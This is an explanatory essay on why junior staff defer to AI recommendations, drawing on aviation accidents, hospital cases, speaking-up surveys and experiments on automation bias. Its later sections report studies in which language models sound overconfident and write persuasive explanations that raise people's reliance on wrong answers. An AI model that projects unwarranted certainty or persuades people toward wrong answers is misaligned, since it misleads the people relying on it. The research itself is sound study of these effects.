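# Why junior staff defer to AI recommendations, and what gets them to object

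## What an authority gradient is and where AI advice enters it

An authority gradient is the difference in power between people who work together, as felt by the person with less of it. When the gradient is steep, that person hesitates to object, even to an obvious mistake. Aviation researchers used the idea to explain why co-pilots kept quiet, and hospitals later applied it to nurses and trainee doctors. It also applies to AI, because software now proposes diagnoses, prices and risk ratings, and employers rely on junior staff to catch the errors. An AI recommendation is an output of this kind that a person may still accept, question or reject. Junior staff often formally have that freedom but do not use it, and there are several competing explanations.

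AI advice can reach the person at the bedside as an order from a senior colleague. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, recalls an elderly woman who arrived at the emergency department by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs fast treatment. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not coping, and he warned that the usual large dose of fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the order. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises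 blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is one man's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. It is useful because it helps locate the mistake. The alert may have been right about the infection. If Hart's reading was correct, the danger came from the standard treatment that the protocol attached to the alert. The charge nurse, who had authority over Hart that the software lacked, then turned that treatment into an order.

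AI advice probably reaches most junior staff through a person or a rule. Sometimes the person is a senior colleague who likes the tool. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, a review of earlier research, describes one study in which senior physicians would encourage junior ones to use AI. A junior who doubts the output then also has to doubt the senior colleague's advice to use it. Sometimes the advice comes through hospital policy. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, although he estimates that about half are false.

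Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, isolate the effect of such rules with an imagined case in which two organisations receive the same AI recommendations on how to share out work. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and anyone who departs from them has to justify it. The software is no more capable in the second, but it has more authority, by which they mean the decision rights and the expectation of compliance that an organisation attaches to an output. Authority in this sense is separate from trust, since an employee may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice and still deny that it has any right to direct them.

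AI agents that work directly in a team make it harder to tell who outranks whom. Workers in *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) were unsure what authority such an agent should have over people. One wondered whether an agent that always had the right answer could simply interrupt. Another noticed that colleagues would patiently explain things to a struggling junior but not to an agent. People can apparently presume that an agent knows more than a junior employee and still treat it with less consideration.

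### The term in aviation and medicine

Albright's *Authority Gradient* defines the gradient for pilots as the perceived or actual difference in power, status or authority between people in a hierarchy. Formal rank, seniority, culture and the climate of the organisation all shape it. Perception matters because, of two first officers of the same rank flying with the same captain, one can find it easy to contradict the captain and the other impossible.

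The idea goes back to Elwyn Edwards, a human-factors researcher who wrote of a "trans-cockpit authority gradient". Edwards believed that there was a best slope and that a crew's gradient could be too steep or too flat. It is too steep when a domineering captain flies with an unassertive co-pilot, and it may be too flat when two pilots have equal rank and qualifications, and each may misunderstand who is in charge. Errors can go uncorrected in either case. The date of the idea is uncertain. In *Trans-cockpit authority gradient* (2023), a thread on a pilots' forum, a researcher looking for the original source had come across both 1975 and 1988. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which extends the concept to work that people delegate to AI, credits a 1992 study, but that study took the term from Edwards.

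Medicine took the term "authority gradient" from aviation in the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an American report on medical error; *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings* gives the same history. The Institute urged hospitals to build a culture in which communication flows freely "regardless of authority gradient", with the cockpit as the model. In aviation, senior pilots had learned to listen and junior ones to state their concerns. Aviation also had a "two-challenge rule": a subordinate who clearly challenges an unsafe situation twice without a satisfactory reply may take over the controls. In 2004 the emergency physicians Karen Cosby and Pat Croskerry published an article on authority gradients in medical error. The comparison with aviation is still in use. *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education* likens a resident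 (a doctor in specialist training) who hesitates to challenge a supervising physician to a first officer who doubts the captain's clearance to take off.

The comparison with a cockpit is limited, because a cockpit has a few people in a clear order of command, while a ward has several professions, each with its own hierarchy. The physician Robert Wachter observes in *Low on the Totem Pole* (2005) that an intensive care nurse knows far more about the setting than a medical student, and often more than senior physicians. Physicians still rank higher in the formal hierarchy.

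### Psychological safety and automation bias

Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that one can ask, admit or object without being punished. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson made the term widely known in the 1990s. Unlike the authority gradient, it concerns what people expect to happen after someone objects, whatever the difference in power, so a captain with full command of the aircraft can still run a psychologically safe crew. Wachter does not use the term but offers a good test of it. A young ward clerk finds no consent form in a patient's chart and holds up a famous, bad-tempered surgeon for ten minutes to make sure that the operating room has called for the right patient. It turns out that the patient is the right one and the paperwork was at fault. The test is whether her colleagues snicker or the hospital's chief executive thanks her. When Wachter asked an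 audience of 1,000 at a patient safety conference how many worked in institutions that would pass, about five people raised their hands. A show of hands is a rough measure, but the test is well chosen because the clerk's worry was groundless, and it is easier to praise a junior who was right.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Yasseri and colleagues describe it as excessive confidence in automated recommendations. It can lead to a commission error, which is doing something wrong because the system said to, such as giving fluids to a patient with failing kidneys because an alert appeared. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, such as overlooking a septic patient because no alert appeared. Automation bias doesn't require a superior to be present, so even a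 head of department working alone can show it. Aviation went through a period of misplaced trust in its own automated systems, which *Flight rules for clinical AI* presents as a lesson for medicine. People who have seen an algorithm make a few errors may instead trust it too little and discount good advice.

### Agreeing, going along and having no view

If Hart had started the fluids, the patient's chart would have shown a nurse who followed the protocol, and it would have looked the same for three different nurses.

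One nurse agrees with the system, having looked at the patient, thought it through and reached the same conclusion, and there is nothing to correct in that. A nurse in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes working like this, trusting AI "only 50%" and going through the reasoning before applying it to the case. Another nurse thinks the fluids are dangerous but gives them anyway. This nurse is going along, which means following a recommendation in public while privately thinking it wrong, as Hart would have done had he obeyed.

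The remaining nurse never asked whether the fluids were a good idea. People who study silence tend to look for a suppressed objection, so they can easily miss a case like this, where there was none. Wachter describes a similar case from the first day of his internship, long before hospital AI. A fellow intern admitted a patient with a heart attack and heart failure but did not prescribe a drug the patient needed. When he was asked why the next morning, the intern answered, "Well, the nurse didn't suggest it." He had left the thinking to someone else rather than weighing the drug and deciding against it, and people can do this just as readily with software.

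Researchers can pull some of this apart by asking for a judgement before they show the machine's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. They made 1,300 assessments. In 801 of them the clinician and the AI already agreed, so nobody had to defer. In the other 499 they differed, and the clinicians accepted the AI's answer 395 times. Without the first diagnosis, those 395 would have been indistinguishable from agreement. The design also forces everyone to form a view, which an ordinary shift does not. What it cannot reveal is whether a clinician who switched had come to believe the AI or had merely given way, since both end with the same final answer. (The switch was usually for the better: 379 of the 395 final diagnoses were correct.)

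Deference means acting on a recommendation in place of one's own judgement. Someone who defers may be persuaded by the recommendation, may go along with it without being persuaded, or may have no judgement of their own.

### Four steps that stop a wrong recommendation

Four things have to happen before a junior can stop a wrong recommendation. The junior has to notice that it is wrong, or at least odd, and trust their own judgement enough to set it against the recommendation. They then have to act, either by speaking up to someone with more power or, if they have the right, by overriding the system. Finally, whoever controls what happens next has to heed them. Hart noticed the catheter, trusted his reading of it and spoke up, but the charge nurse did not heed him. He could refuse to give the fluids himself, but it took a physician, who happened to be there, to change the treatment.

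Each of the four main explanations of deference places the chief failure at a different point in this sequence.

If juniors defer because they know too little, they don't notice the problem. A nurse who does not know what a dialysis catheter implies for fluids has no objection to raise, so encouragement to speak up won't help. If they defer because the machine seems too sophisticated to question, the nurse sees the catheter and has a doubt, but doesn't trust their own judgement and assumes the system has allowed for it. If they defer out of fear of rank, the failure comes later, when the nurse is fairly sure the order is wrong but says nothing because it came from the charge nurse.

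The explanation based on rules and penalties places the main failure at the last step, acting on the objection. Someone may raise a sound objection and be heard, but the protocol gives nobody a reason to act on it, and the objector is held responsible for the delay. These rules may not bind everyone equally. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a geriatrician expected that an experienced doctor could sometimes bypass an AI's instruction, whereas someone "much more junior" would have to follow it.

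The steps overlap, which makes the explanations harder to test than the scheme suggests. Rank can affect judgment before anyone is afraid. In *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) found that inexperienced pilots who read identical descriptions of two crew members still expected the captain to be more skilled. A first officer who thinks this way may drop a correct doubt without feeling silenced. Automation bias can likewise keep people from noticing an error, because they do not check for one.

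What people expect at a later step in the sequence can also affect earlier ones. In the case Wachter discusses, a medical student saw a colleague insert a urinary catheter into a child without sterile preparation. The student was new to the setting, assumed that practice was different with children, and kept quiet. Three days later the child had a fever and a urine culture had grown bacteria, and the student told the team. One senior physician objected that the family might have overheard, and another said that the student should have spoken at the time. Neither thanked the student. The student first kept quiet out of self-doubt, but after that response might well keep quiet again for fear of criticism. Wachter thinks that health workers learn to tell themselves "it's probably okay" rather than risk the stigma of a false alarm. By then it is hard to tell whether they lack confidence or are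 protecting themselves, and even they may not know.

### Two meanings of "junior"

"Junior" can mean low in rank or low in experience, and the four explanations depend on the difference. Fear of rank should affect anyone with a powerful superior, however skilled, while lack of knowledge should affect beginners of any rank. Wachter makes the same distinction by saying that status at work comes from being *an* authority, being *in* authority, or both. The medical student had neither kind of status. Hart was outranked but experienced, and the other nurses who voice doubts about AI in Scientific American have 13 to 37 years of experience, so their readiness to object shows little about how a nurse in the first month would behave.

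Most studies cannot separate the effects of rank and experience, because in most workplaces the two rise together. In the middle-ear study, when doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors accepted its recommendation in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. Professors know more about ears than residents do and have less to fear from anyone, and either fact could explain the gap. Seniority alone would not predict the difference among residents, since the senior ones accepted the AI's answer slightly more often than the junior ones. To tell rank from experience, a study would need people who have more of one but less of the other, such as a veteran nurse taking orders from a newly qualified doctor.

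## The view that rank keeps juniors quiet

The most familiar explanation of deference is that juniors see a mistake but do not dare to mention it. The most useful cases for judging this explanation involve people who were low in rank but knew their work, and aviation has several. Cockpit recorders also preserve what a crew said in its last minutes, which sometimes lets investigators tell whether anyone had doubts and kept them back. Almost all of this evidence predates workplace AI, and most of it concerns orders from people rather than advice from machines.

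### Hinting at the captain

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8, was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a thump and no light came on to confirm that the wheels had locked. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew investigated. His first officer had been with the airline for 13 years and his flight engineer for 11. Both mentioned fuel, and the engineer warned that another 15 minutes would leave them running low, but neither told the captain explicitly that they had to land at once. The engines ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

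The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, mainly blamed the captain for not watching the fuel and not responding properly when his crew brought it up. It said the other two crew members had either not fully grasped how critical the fuel was or failed to get their concern across. Only the second possibility supports the rank explanation, and the Board did not choose between them. It also recommended assertiveness training for junior crew. That recommendation helped start crew resource management, which airlines later adopted to train crews to communicate and challenge each other.

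The co-pilot of Air Florida Flight 90 noticed during take-off that something was wrong. On 13 January 1982 his Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm. The crew had left the engine anti-ice system off, ice had blocked the probes that measure thrust, and the gauges showed far more thrust than the engines were producing. As the aircraft gathered speed, the co-pilot, who was flying, said, "That don't seem right, does it?" and then "that's not right". The captain answered that it was. The co-pilot said, "Naw, I don't think that's right," and a moment later, "Ah, maybe it is." The captain continued the take-off. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

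The first officer had asked a question, turned it into a statement and then taken it back. A hint like this protects the speaker, who can withdraw it if the captain disagrees, but it also lets the captain end the discussion with a brief reply. In *The Quantitative Study of Communicative Success* (1988), the linguist Charlotte Linde found from cockpit transcripts that subordinates softened their requests more than their superiors did, and that softened suggestions failed more often.

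Two accidents cannot show how common the pattern is, but in 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major US airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally take turns, so the person who should have caught the error was usually the subordinate. Among crews with available records, nearly three-quarters were on their first day together, and a first officer who has just met the captain does not yet know how the captain reacts to being corrected.

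These figures are what we would expect if rank silences people, because a captain can correct a first officer more freely than a first officer can correct a captain. But they could have other causes, such as captains keeping the difficult landings for themselves. The NTSB also put failing to notice an error and failing to challenge it into one category, while the rank explanation applies only to failing to challenge.

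### Asiana 214

The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, involved both rank and automation. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) gives the pilots' histories. Lee Kang Kuk, who was flying, was new to the 777 and training to be a captain on it. He was junior in his role that day, but he had 9,684 flight hours and had been a captain on other aircraft for years. The instructor beside him had 12,307 hours, commanded the flight, and was supervising a trainee for the first time. A relief first officer watched from the seat behind them.

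The weather was fine, but the runway's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the right angle, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye. The trainee had never done this in a 777 outside the simulator. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, published extracts from his interviews with investigators, in which he said he was "very concerned" about the approach. He kept this to himself before anything had gone wrong, because other pilots were managing the approach and he felt unable to say that he couldn't. According to the Associated Press (2013), he also did not want to fail his training flight and embarrass himself.

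About five nautical miles out, the aircraft was too high, so the trainee selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. He had earlier set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was now below that, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to maintain a chosen speed, into "hold", a mode in which it no longer controls speed. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, none of the three pilots noticed the change. The trainee believed the autothrottle was always working and would never let the aircraft fly too slowly.

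At 500 feet the aircraft had just slowed to the correct speed of 137 knots and was only slightly high, but its engines were still idling and it was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on its path. Asiana's rules required the crew to climb away and try again, which is called a go-around, but they continued. At about 200 feet the lights beside the runway showed four reds, meaning the aircraft was far too low, and the instructor said, "It's low." The trainee thought he meant height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. By the time the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward and called for a go-around, the aircraft could no longer complete one, and three passengers died.

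Because the trainee was flying from the captain's seat, investigators asked whether he had felt able to order the go-around himself. He answered that "the instructor pilot got the authority" and that people at a lower level found it very hard even to think about ordering one. His answer supports the rank explanation more directly than most statements subordinates make after accidents.

Rank explains less of the crash than it seems to. By the NTSB's account, the crew became aware of the low speed and low path at about 200 feet and began the go-around below 100. At the rate the aircraft was sinking, that leaves seven to nine seconds in which the trainee knew of the danger and waited for his superior. Before then, neither he nor the instructor had noticed the loss of speed, so he could not have reported it. William Bramble, one of the NTSB's investigators, explained in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans,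 2015) that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed and the trainee at least 24, because both thought the autothrottle was maintaining their speed. When they did notice, the instructor hesitated too, even though he had the authority the trainee was deferring to. Each man believed that the other had to order the go-around, and Bramble thought inconsistent company policies might be the reason.

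Rank probably did more harm earlier, and less visibly. Bramble described how the training blurred the two men's jobs, as the instructor started doing things that belonged to the pilot flying and the trainee became more deferential than normal. This disrupted the routine in which the pilot flying calls out each change of mode and the other pilot checks it. The trainee did not call out "flight level change", and the instructor, busy with the flaps, did not see the change. Deference is usually blamed for stopping people from mentioning a problem, but here it kept them from noticing one.

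The relief first officer, the lowest-ranking man in the cockpit, did speak up, but not at first. When the aircraft was higher up, he thought it was descending too fast and "prepared in his mind to recommend something", according to the Associated Press' *Crash probe renews debate over culture in aviation*, but he kept it to himself. Lower down he called out "sink rate, sir" three times (four in another Associated Press story), and the two captains, though slow to respond, reduced the descent. He later explained that Asiana allowed a descent of no more than 1,000 feet a minute below 1,000 feet. This is a single case, but the limit plausibly made the difference, because he could report that the aircraft had exceeded it without judging his superiors' flying.

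### The objection that it was Korean culture

Many commentators read the same interviews as evidence about Korea. After the crash, National Geographic (2013) recalled Malcolm Gladwell's earlier argument that cultural norms in Korea and Colombia discouraged people from directly questioning authority and had contributed to previous accidents. The trainee told investigators "that is our culture". He had flown without sunglasses because wearing them next to his instructor would have been impolite, even though he reported that a bright light had briefly blinded him. *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* (Thomas, 2014) quotes Najmedin Meshkati, a University of Southern California professor who studies culture and aviation safety, as calling the relations in that cockpit a textbook example of cultural factors. If so, employers elsewhere might learn little from Asiana 214.

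The NTSB did not adopt this explanation. In its final findings in June 2014, it blamed the crew's mismanaged descent, the trainee's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. It named five contributing factors: complex automation that Boeing and Asiana had described inadequately, non-standard communication in the cockpit, the trainee's poor preparation for visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. (Boeing disputed the finding about its automation.) Neither list includes national culture or rank, though the Board did not show that they were irrelevant. At its hearing in December 2013, when much of the press coverage about culture appeared, its chairman told reporters that culture had not been an emphasis and asked them to reserve judgement. Bramble attributed the deference he described to the fact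 that this was a training flight.

There are better reasons to doubt that Korean culture was the main cause. The crews of United 173 and Air Florida 90 were American, as were the airlines in the 1994 review. Continuing a bad approach is normal everywhere, and the NTSB cited industry figures showing that crews went on to land in about 97% of unstable approaches. Patrick Smith, a pilot who writes about flying, pointed out that Korean aviation in 2013 was very different from what it had been before its reforms. The trainee had taken crew resource management courses "frequently", and he told investigators that Asiana encouraged junior pilots to speak up. Culture may well have made his authority gradient steeper, but people have also kept quiet because of rank in places with quite different manners. John McGraw, a former Federal Aviation Administration official, told the Associated Press that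 people in many cultures don't want to challenge their superiors.

### What crews and trainee doctors report

Accident investigations overrepresent silence, because a first officer who speaks up in time prevents the crash that would have been investigated. Surveys about ordinary work avoid this bias. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about occasions when they had thought it necessary to speak up. Respondents had kept silent on about half of those occasions. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often, and captains least often. Common reasons were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment and operational pressure.

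This is good evidence for the rank explanation because the question covers only people who already had a concern, so ignorance cannot account for their silence. However, the answers rely on memory, and nobody checked whether the concerns were sound. Captains also sometimes kept quiet, although no one on board outranked them, so some of the silence must have another cause, such as a wish to keep the crew on good terms.

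*Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats* (Martinez, Lehmann, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) found that 71% of trainee doctors said they would raise a safety threat with an attending physician (the senior doctor in charge), but only 20% said they would raise unprofessional behaviour. These two figures are often used to represent the whole problem in medicine. They come from an anonymous survey sent to 1,800 interns and residents at six American academic medical centres in 2013 and 2014, of whom 837 replied. The respondents, who were junior in both rank and experience, read two short scenes. In one, a clinician broke the sterile field while placing a central catheter, a tube into a large vein. In the other, a clinician on a ward round was texting instead of paying attention. The respondents rated how likely they were to speak up if that clinician were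 a nurse, an intern, a resident or an attending.

The 71% and 20% cover only the 251 respondents who saw a high potential for harm to the patient. *Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figures without this limit. Willingness to speak up was lower among all respondents. Murphy's article for the American Medical Association, *To err is human. To speak up?*, puts it at about six in ten for the broken sterile field and 9% for the texting.

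Murphy also reports a comparison that isolates rank better than the famous pair does. About nine in ten respondents would mention the broken sterile field to a nurse, an intern or a resident, against six in ten for an attending. Only the position of the person at fault differs; the breach and the respondent's knowledge of sterile technique are the same. An attending's rank therefore seems to prevent about a third of the objections, though a majority would still object. These are survey answers about a hypothetical breach, given with no attending present. For real incidents, Martinez and colleagues have only respondents' own recollections. Of those who had seen a traditional safety threat, 71% said they had spoken up, against 46% of those who had seen unprofessional behaviour.

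People are much less likely to speak up about texting than about a broken sterile field. Martinez suggested to Murphy that this is because a lapse of professionalism looks deliberate and reflects on the person's character, so the trainee expects a more hostile reply. Fear of conflict was a barrier for 58% of respondents when the problem was unprofessional behaviour and 42% when it was a safety threat. The survey didn't ask about AI, but if the pattern carries over, juniors should find it fairly easy to report that a system has misread a scan and much harder to tell an attending that he accepted the reading without looking.

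The same person may also speak up on one occasion and stay silent on another. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed 771 health trainees with clinical experience in Colombia, Mexico and Spain about their previous month. Nearly nine in ten had had a safety concern and 69% had stopped a colleague from making an error, yet more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. The senior person's behaviour seems to matter a great deal. Jabaley and colleagues cite research on intensive care rounds in which the attending's inclusiveness was the strongest predictor of psychological safety, while the team member's profession made no significant difference. They also describe subordinates who stopped speaking up about end-of-life care after a reprimand. Seniors may not realise how much their juniors leave unsaid, since physicians consistently rate collaboration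 higher than nurses do.

### Nurses who took orders by telephone

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) tested whether nurses would obey an improper order from a doctor. A man the nurse did not know telephoned her hospital ward in the evening, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of "Astroten". The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not authorised for use on the ward, and hospital policy forbade orders by telephone. Of 22 nurses, 21 went to give the capsules, which held only sugar, before an observer stopped them. When Hofling's team described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 predicted that they would refuse.

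Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson (1977) reported a similar experiment in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, and 16 of 18 nurses did not comply. They had changed the drug to Valium, which the nurses knew well, at a dose that was clearly too high. The caller now used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff. The nurses were also free to talk to colleagues before acting, and many of them checked.

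Because all this changed at once, the two experiments cannot show which change mattered. Nurses had also become more willing to question doctors and more worried about lawsuits in the years between, which may have mattered too. But the caller in 1977 still had a doctor's authority, and a familiar name should, if anything, have made nurses more likely to obey than a stranger's. Rank was not enough to make most nurses obey when they were not also uninformed and isolated.

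Hofling's earlier result is also weaker evidence that fear keeps juniors quiet than its fame suggests. In interviews afterwards, only about half of the nurses said they had noticed the excessive dose. Those who noticed and went ahead anyway fit the rank explanation. The others had no objection to suppress, though they may have read the label less carefully because a doctor had chosen the dose. The nurses in both experiments were qualified, so they ranked below the doctor but did not necessarily have less experience.

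### How a machine could acquire rank

Software has no rank and cannot take offence, so if fear of rank explains why juniors defer to an AI recommendation, they must fear the people behind it. A head of department chose the system, the hospital paid for it, and a committee wrote its alerts into the protocol. A nurse who calls an alert wrong may seem to be telling all of them that they chose badly, and she may expect the same response as if she had contradicted them in person. The charge nurse in Henderson lent her own authority to a sepsis alert when she cited it and repeated her order. A head of department who has championed a system could lend authority to its alerts in the same way, even when absent.

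Parts of this argument have support. Some senior physicians do encourage juniors to use AI. Air Florida's first officer doubted an instrument reading that his captain had just vouched for, so he could not press the doubt without contradicting the captain. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* describes Asiana's policy as "maximum use of automation", and a former pilot told investigators that crews seldom got to practise visual approaches. But the crew of Flight 214 trusted the autothrottle because they misunderstood it, and none of them doubted it and kept quiet out of respect for that policy.

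The idea that objecting to an AI means objecting to its sponsors is an inference. Hofling's nurses took orders from a supposed doctor, and the aircrew and trainees answered survey questions about colleagues. None of these researchers tested the same machine advice with and without a senior sponsor.

A machine could also make it easier for juniors to object, because they can blame it instead of a superior. "The system seems to have got this one wrong" is easier to say than "you have got this one wrong". If the attending is openly sceptical of the tool, overriding it might even please her. If rank is what matters, juniors should defer most when a powerful person has a stake in the system's success and least when that person doubts it, however advanced the system looks.

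An experiment could check this by giving two groups of junior staff the same wrong recommendation. The head of department would introduce the tool to one group as her own choice, and nobody would vouch for it to the other. The researchers would collect everyone's private judgement before asking for a public decision. If the groups privately judged the case alike but the first objected less in public, her rank would be keeping them quiet about the tool's mistake. If the first group also rated the recommendation more highly in private, they would be treating her endorsement as evidence that the tool is good, which involves no fear.

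## The view that the machine looks too advanced to question

People also follow wrong advice from machines when no superior is present and nobody has vouched for the system. One explanation is that the machine looks too capable to doubt, so a junior employee who notices a problem dismisses it.

There is plenty of evidence, some of it from the 1990s, that people give too much weight to wrong advice from machines. It is harder to show that they do so because the machine looks sophisticated, since they may not be checking the advice at all.

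### Students and pilots with a fallible aid

In the 1990s NASA funded research by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier into how automation affects the people who monitor it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student flew eight simulated flights alone, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give bad instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right.

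Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average. Only one student never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

Fear of rank cannot easily explain this, because the experimenter sat apart and had warned the students about the aid. The students also had the information they needed, since the correct reading was on the same screen. They did have some reason to rely on the aid, because it usually helped. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with about 84 for those without it.

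Undergraduates earning course credit have little at stake, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar behaviour in pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand of five other indicators they could use to confirm an engine fire. When the crew alerting system showed a false fire message, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

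The pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it. Skitka and her colleagues thought that people might treat a computer as an authority smarter than they are. But Aviation Today lists this alongside other possible causes, including a preference for the least mental effort and a tendency to slack off when a person or machine shares the job. It also suggests that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he has fallen behind, rather than that the machine is wrong. In that case, his self-doubt results from his inattention.

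### Changing only the label

The cockpit studies cannot show which features of the automation persuaded people. To test whether looking advanced makes a machine more persuasive, researchers have to keep its advice the same and change how the machine looks.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, changed only the label. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that the figure was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those people's guesses. The researchers then measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

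weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, then moves to 153 after seeing advice of 163, has gone halfway towards the advice and scores 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for advice labelled as coming from "an algorithm" and 0.30 for the same advice labelled as coming from other people, so the algorithm label increased its influence by about half. Algorithm advice also had more influence when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and her colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

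This is clean evidence that a machine label can add credibility, but the effect does not look much like awe. Even people who thought an algorithm had produced the figure moved their estimates less than halfway towards it. The advice was also excellent, because the man weighed 164 pounds, so people who relied on it more became more accurate. People who were more comfortable with numbers relied on the algorithm more, but if awe were the cause, the less numerate should have been more impressed.

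In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose a statistical model over another participant, and 66% chose it over their own judgement. Everyone had read that the model was "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts". No group read a plainer description, so the experiment cannot show whether the praise made any difference.

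### Jargon, length and fluency

Irrelevant technical detail can make a claim seem more impressive. In *The nonsense math effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research abstracts, some of which had an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not prefer the abstracts with the equation, but people from other fields tended to. The experiment did not involve AI, but it isolates the effect of looking technical, because the equation added no information.

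Language models can have a similar effect with ordinary prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. People were least confident in answers that came with "I am not sure", more confident when the model was "somewhat sure", and most confident when the explanation expressed high confidence. It is sensible to trust hedged answers less, but users lose that useful warning when a model always sounds certain.

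*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) shows that a model's confidence can make its users more confident. Its 1,364 participants answered questions, and some then saw a language model's answer and stated confidence. In that group, accuracy rose from about 62% to 70%, while people's confidence in their own answers rose roughly twice as much, from about 69% to 85%.

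Consistency may reassure people in the same way. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes earlier work in which users largely noticed whether a model's responses were consistent but were less sensitive to whether they were correct. A junior employee might reasonably grow suspicious of a colleague who gave two different answers to the same question, but would not have that clue when a system repeats the same mistake in the same assured tone.

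*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared language models with human advisers who tried to persuade people of an answer. Participants rated the models as more persuasive, more likeable and more reliable. But the models' messages were about four times as long as the humans', so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from length.

Two other findings from that experiment count against the idea that people are persuaded simply because the adviser is a machine. Of those who talked to a model, 94% knew that it was one, and the few who took it for a human were, if anything, more likely to be persuaded. A helpful track record also made the models more persuasive, but it had no such effect for the human advisers. People who give more weight to an adviser that has been right before are responding to evidence, although this will mislead them when a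 usually reliable system is wrong.

### Persuasive explanations

Many AI systems now explain their recommendations, partly so that users can catch mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to be more or less persuasive. People relied more on the AI's predictions when given an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. People who read persuasive explanations were less likely to beat the AI's own accuracy than people who saw a neutral explanation or only the prediction.

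This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the explanations changed people's behaviour without helping them judge the advice. It also shows that haste isn't the only factor, since people took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, though some of the extra time must have gone on reading.

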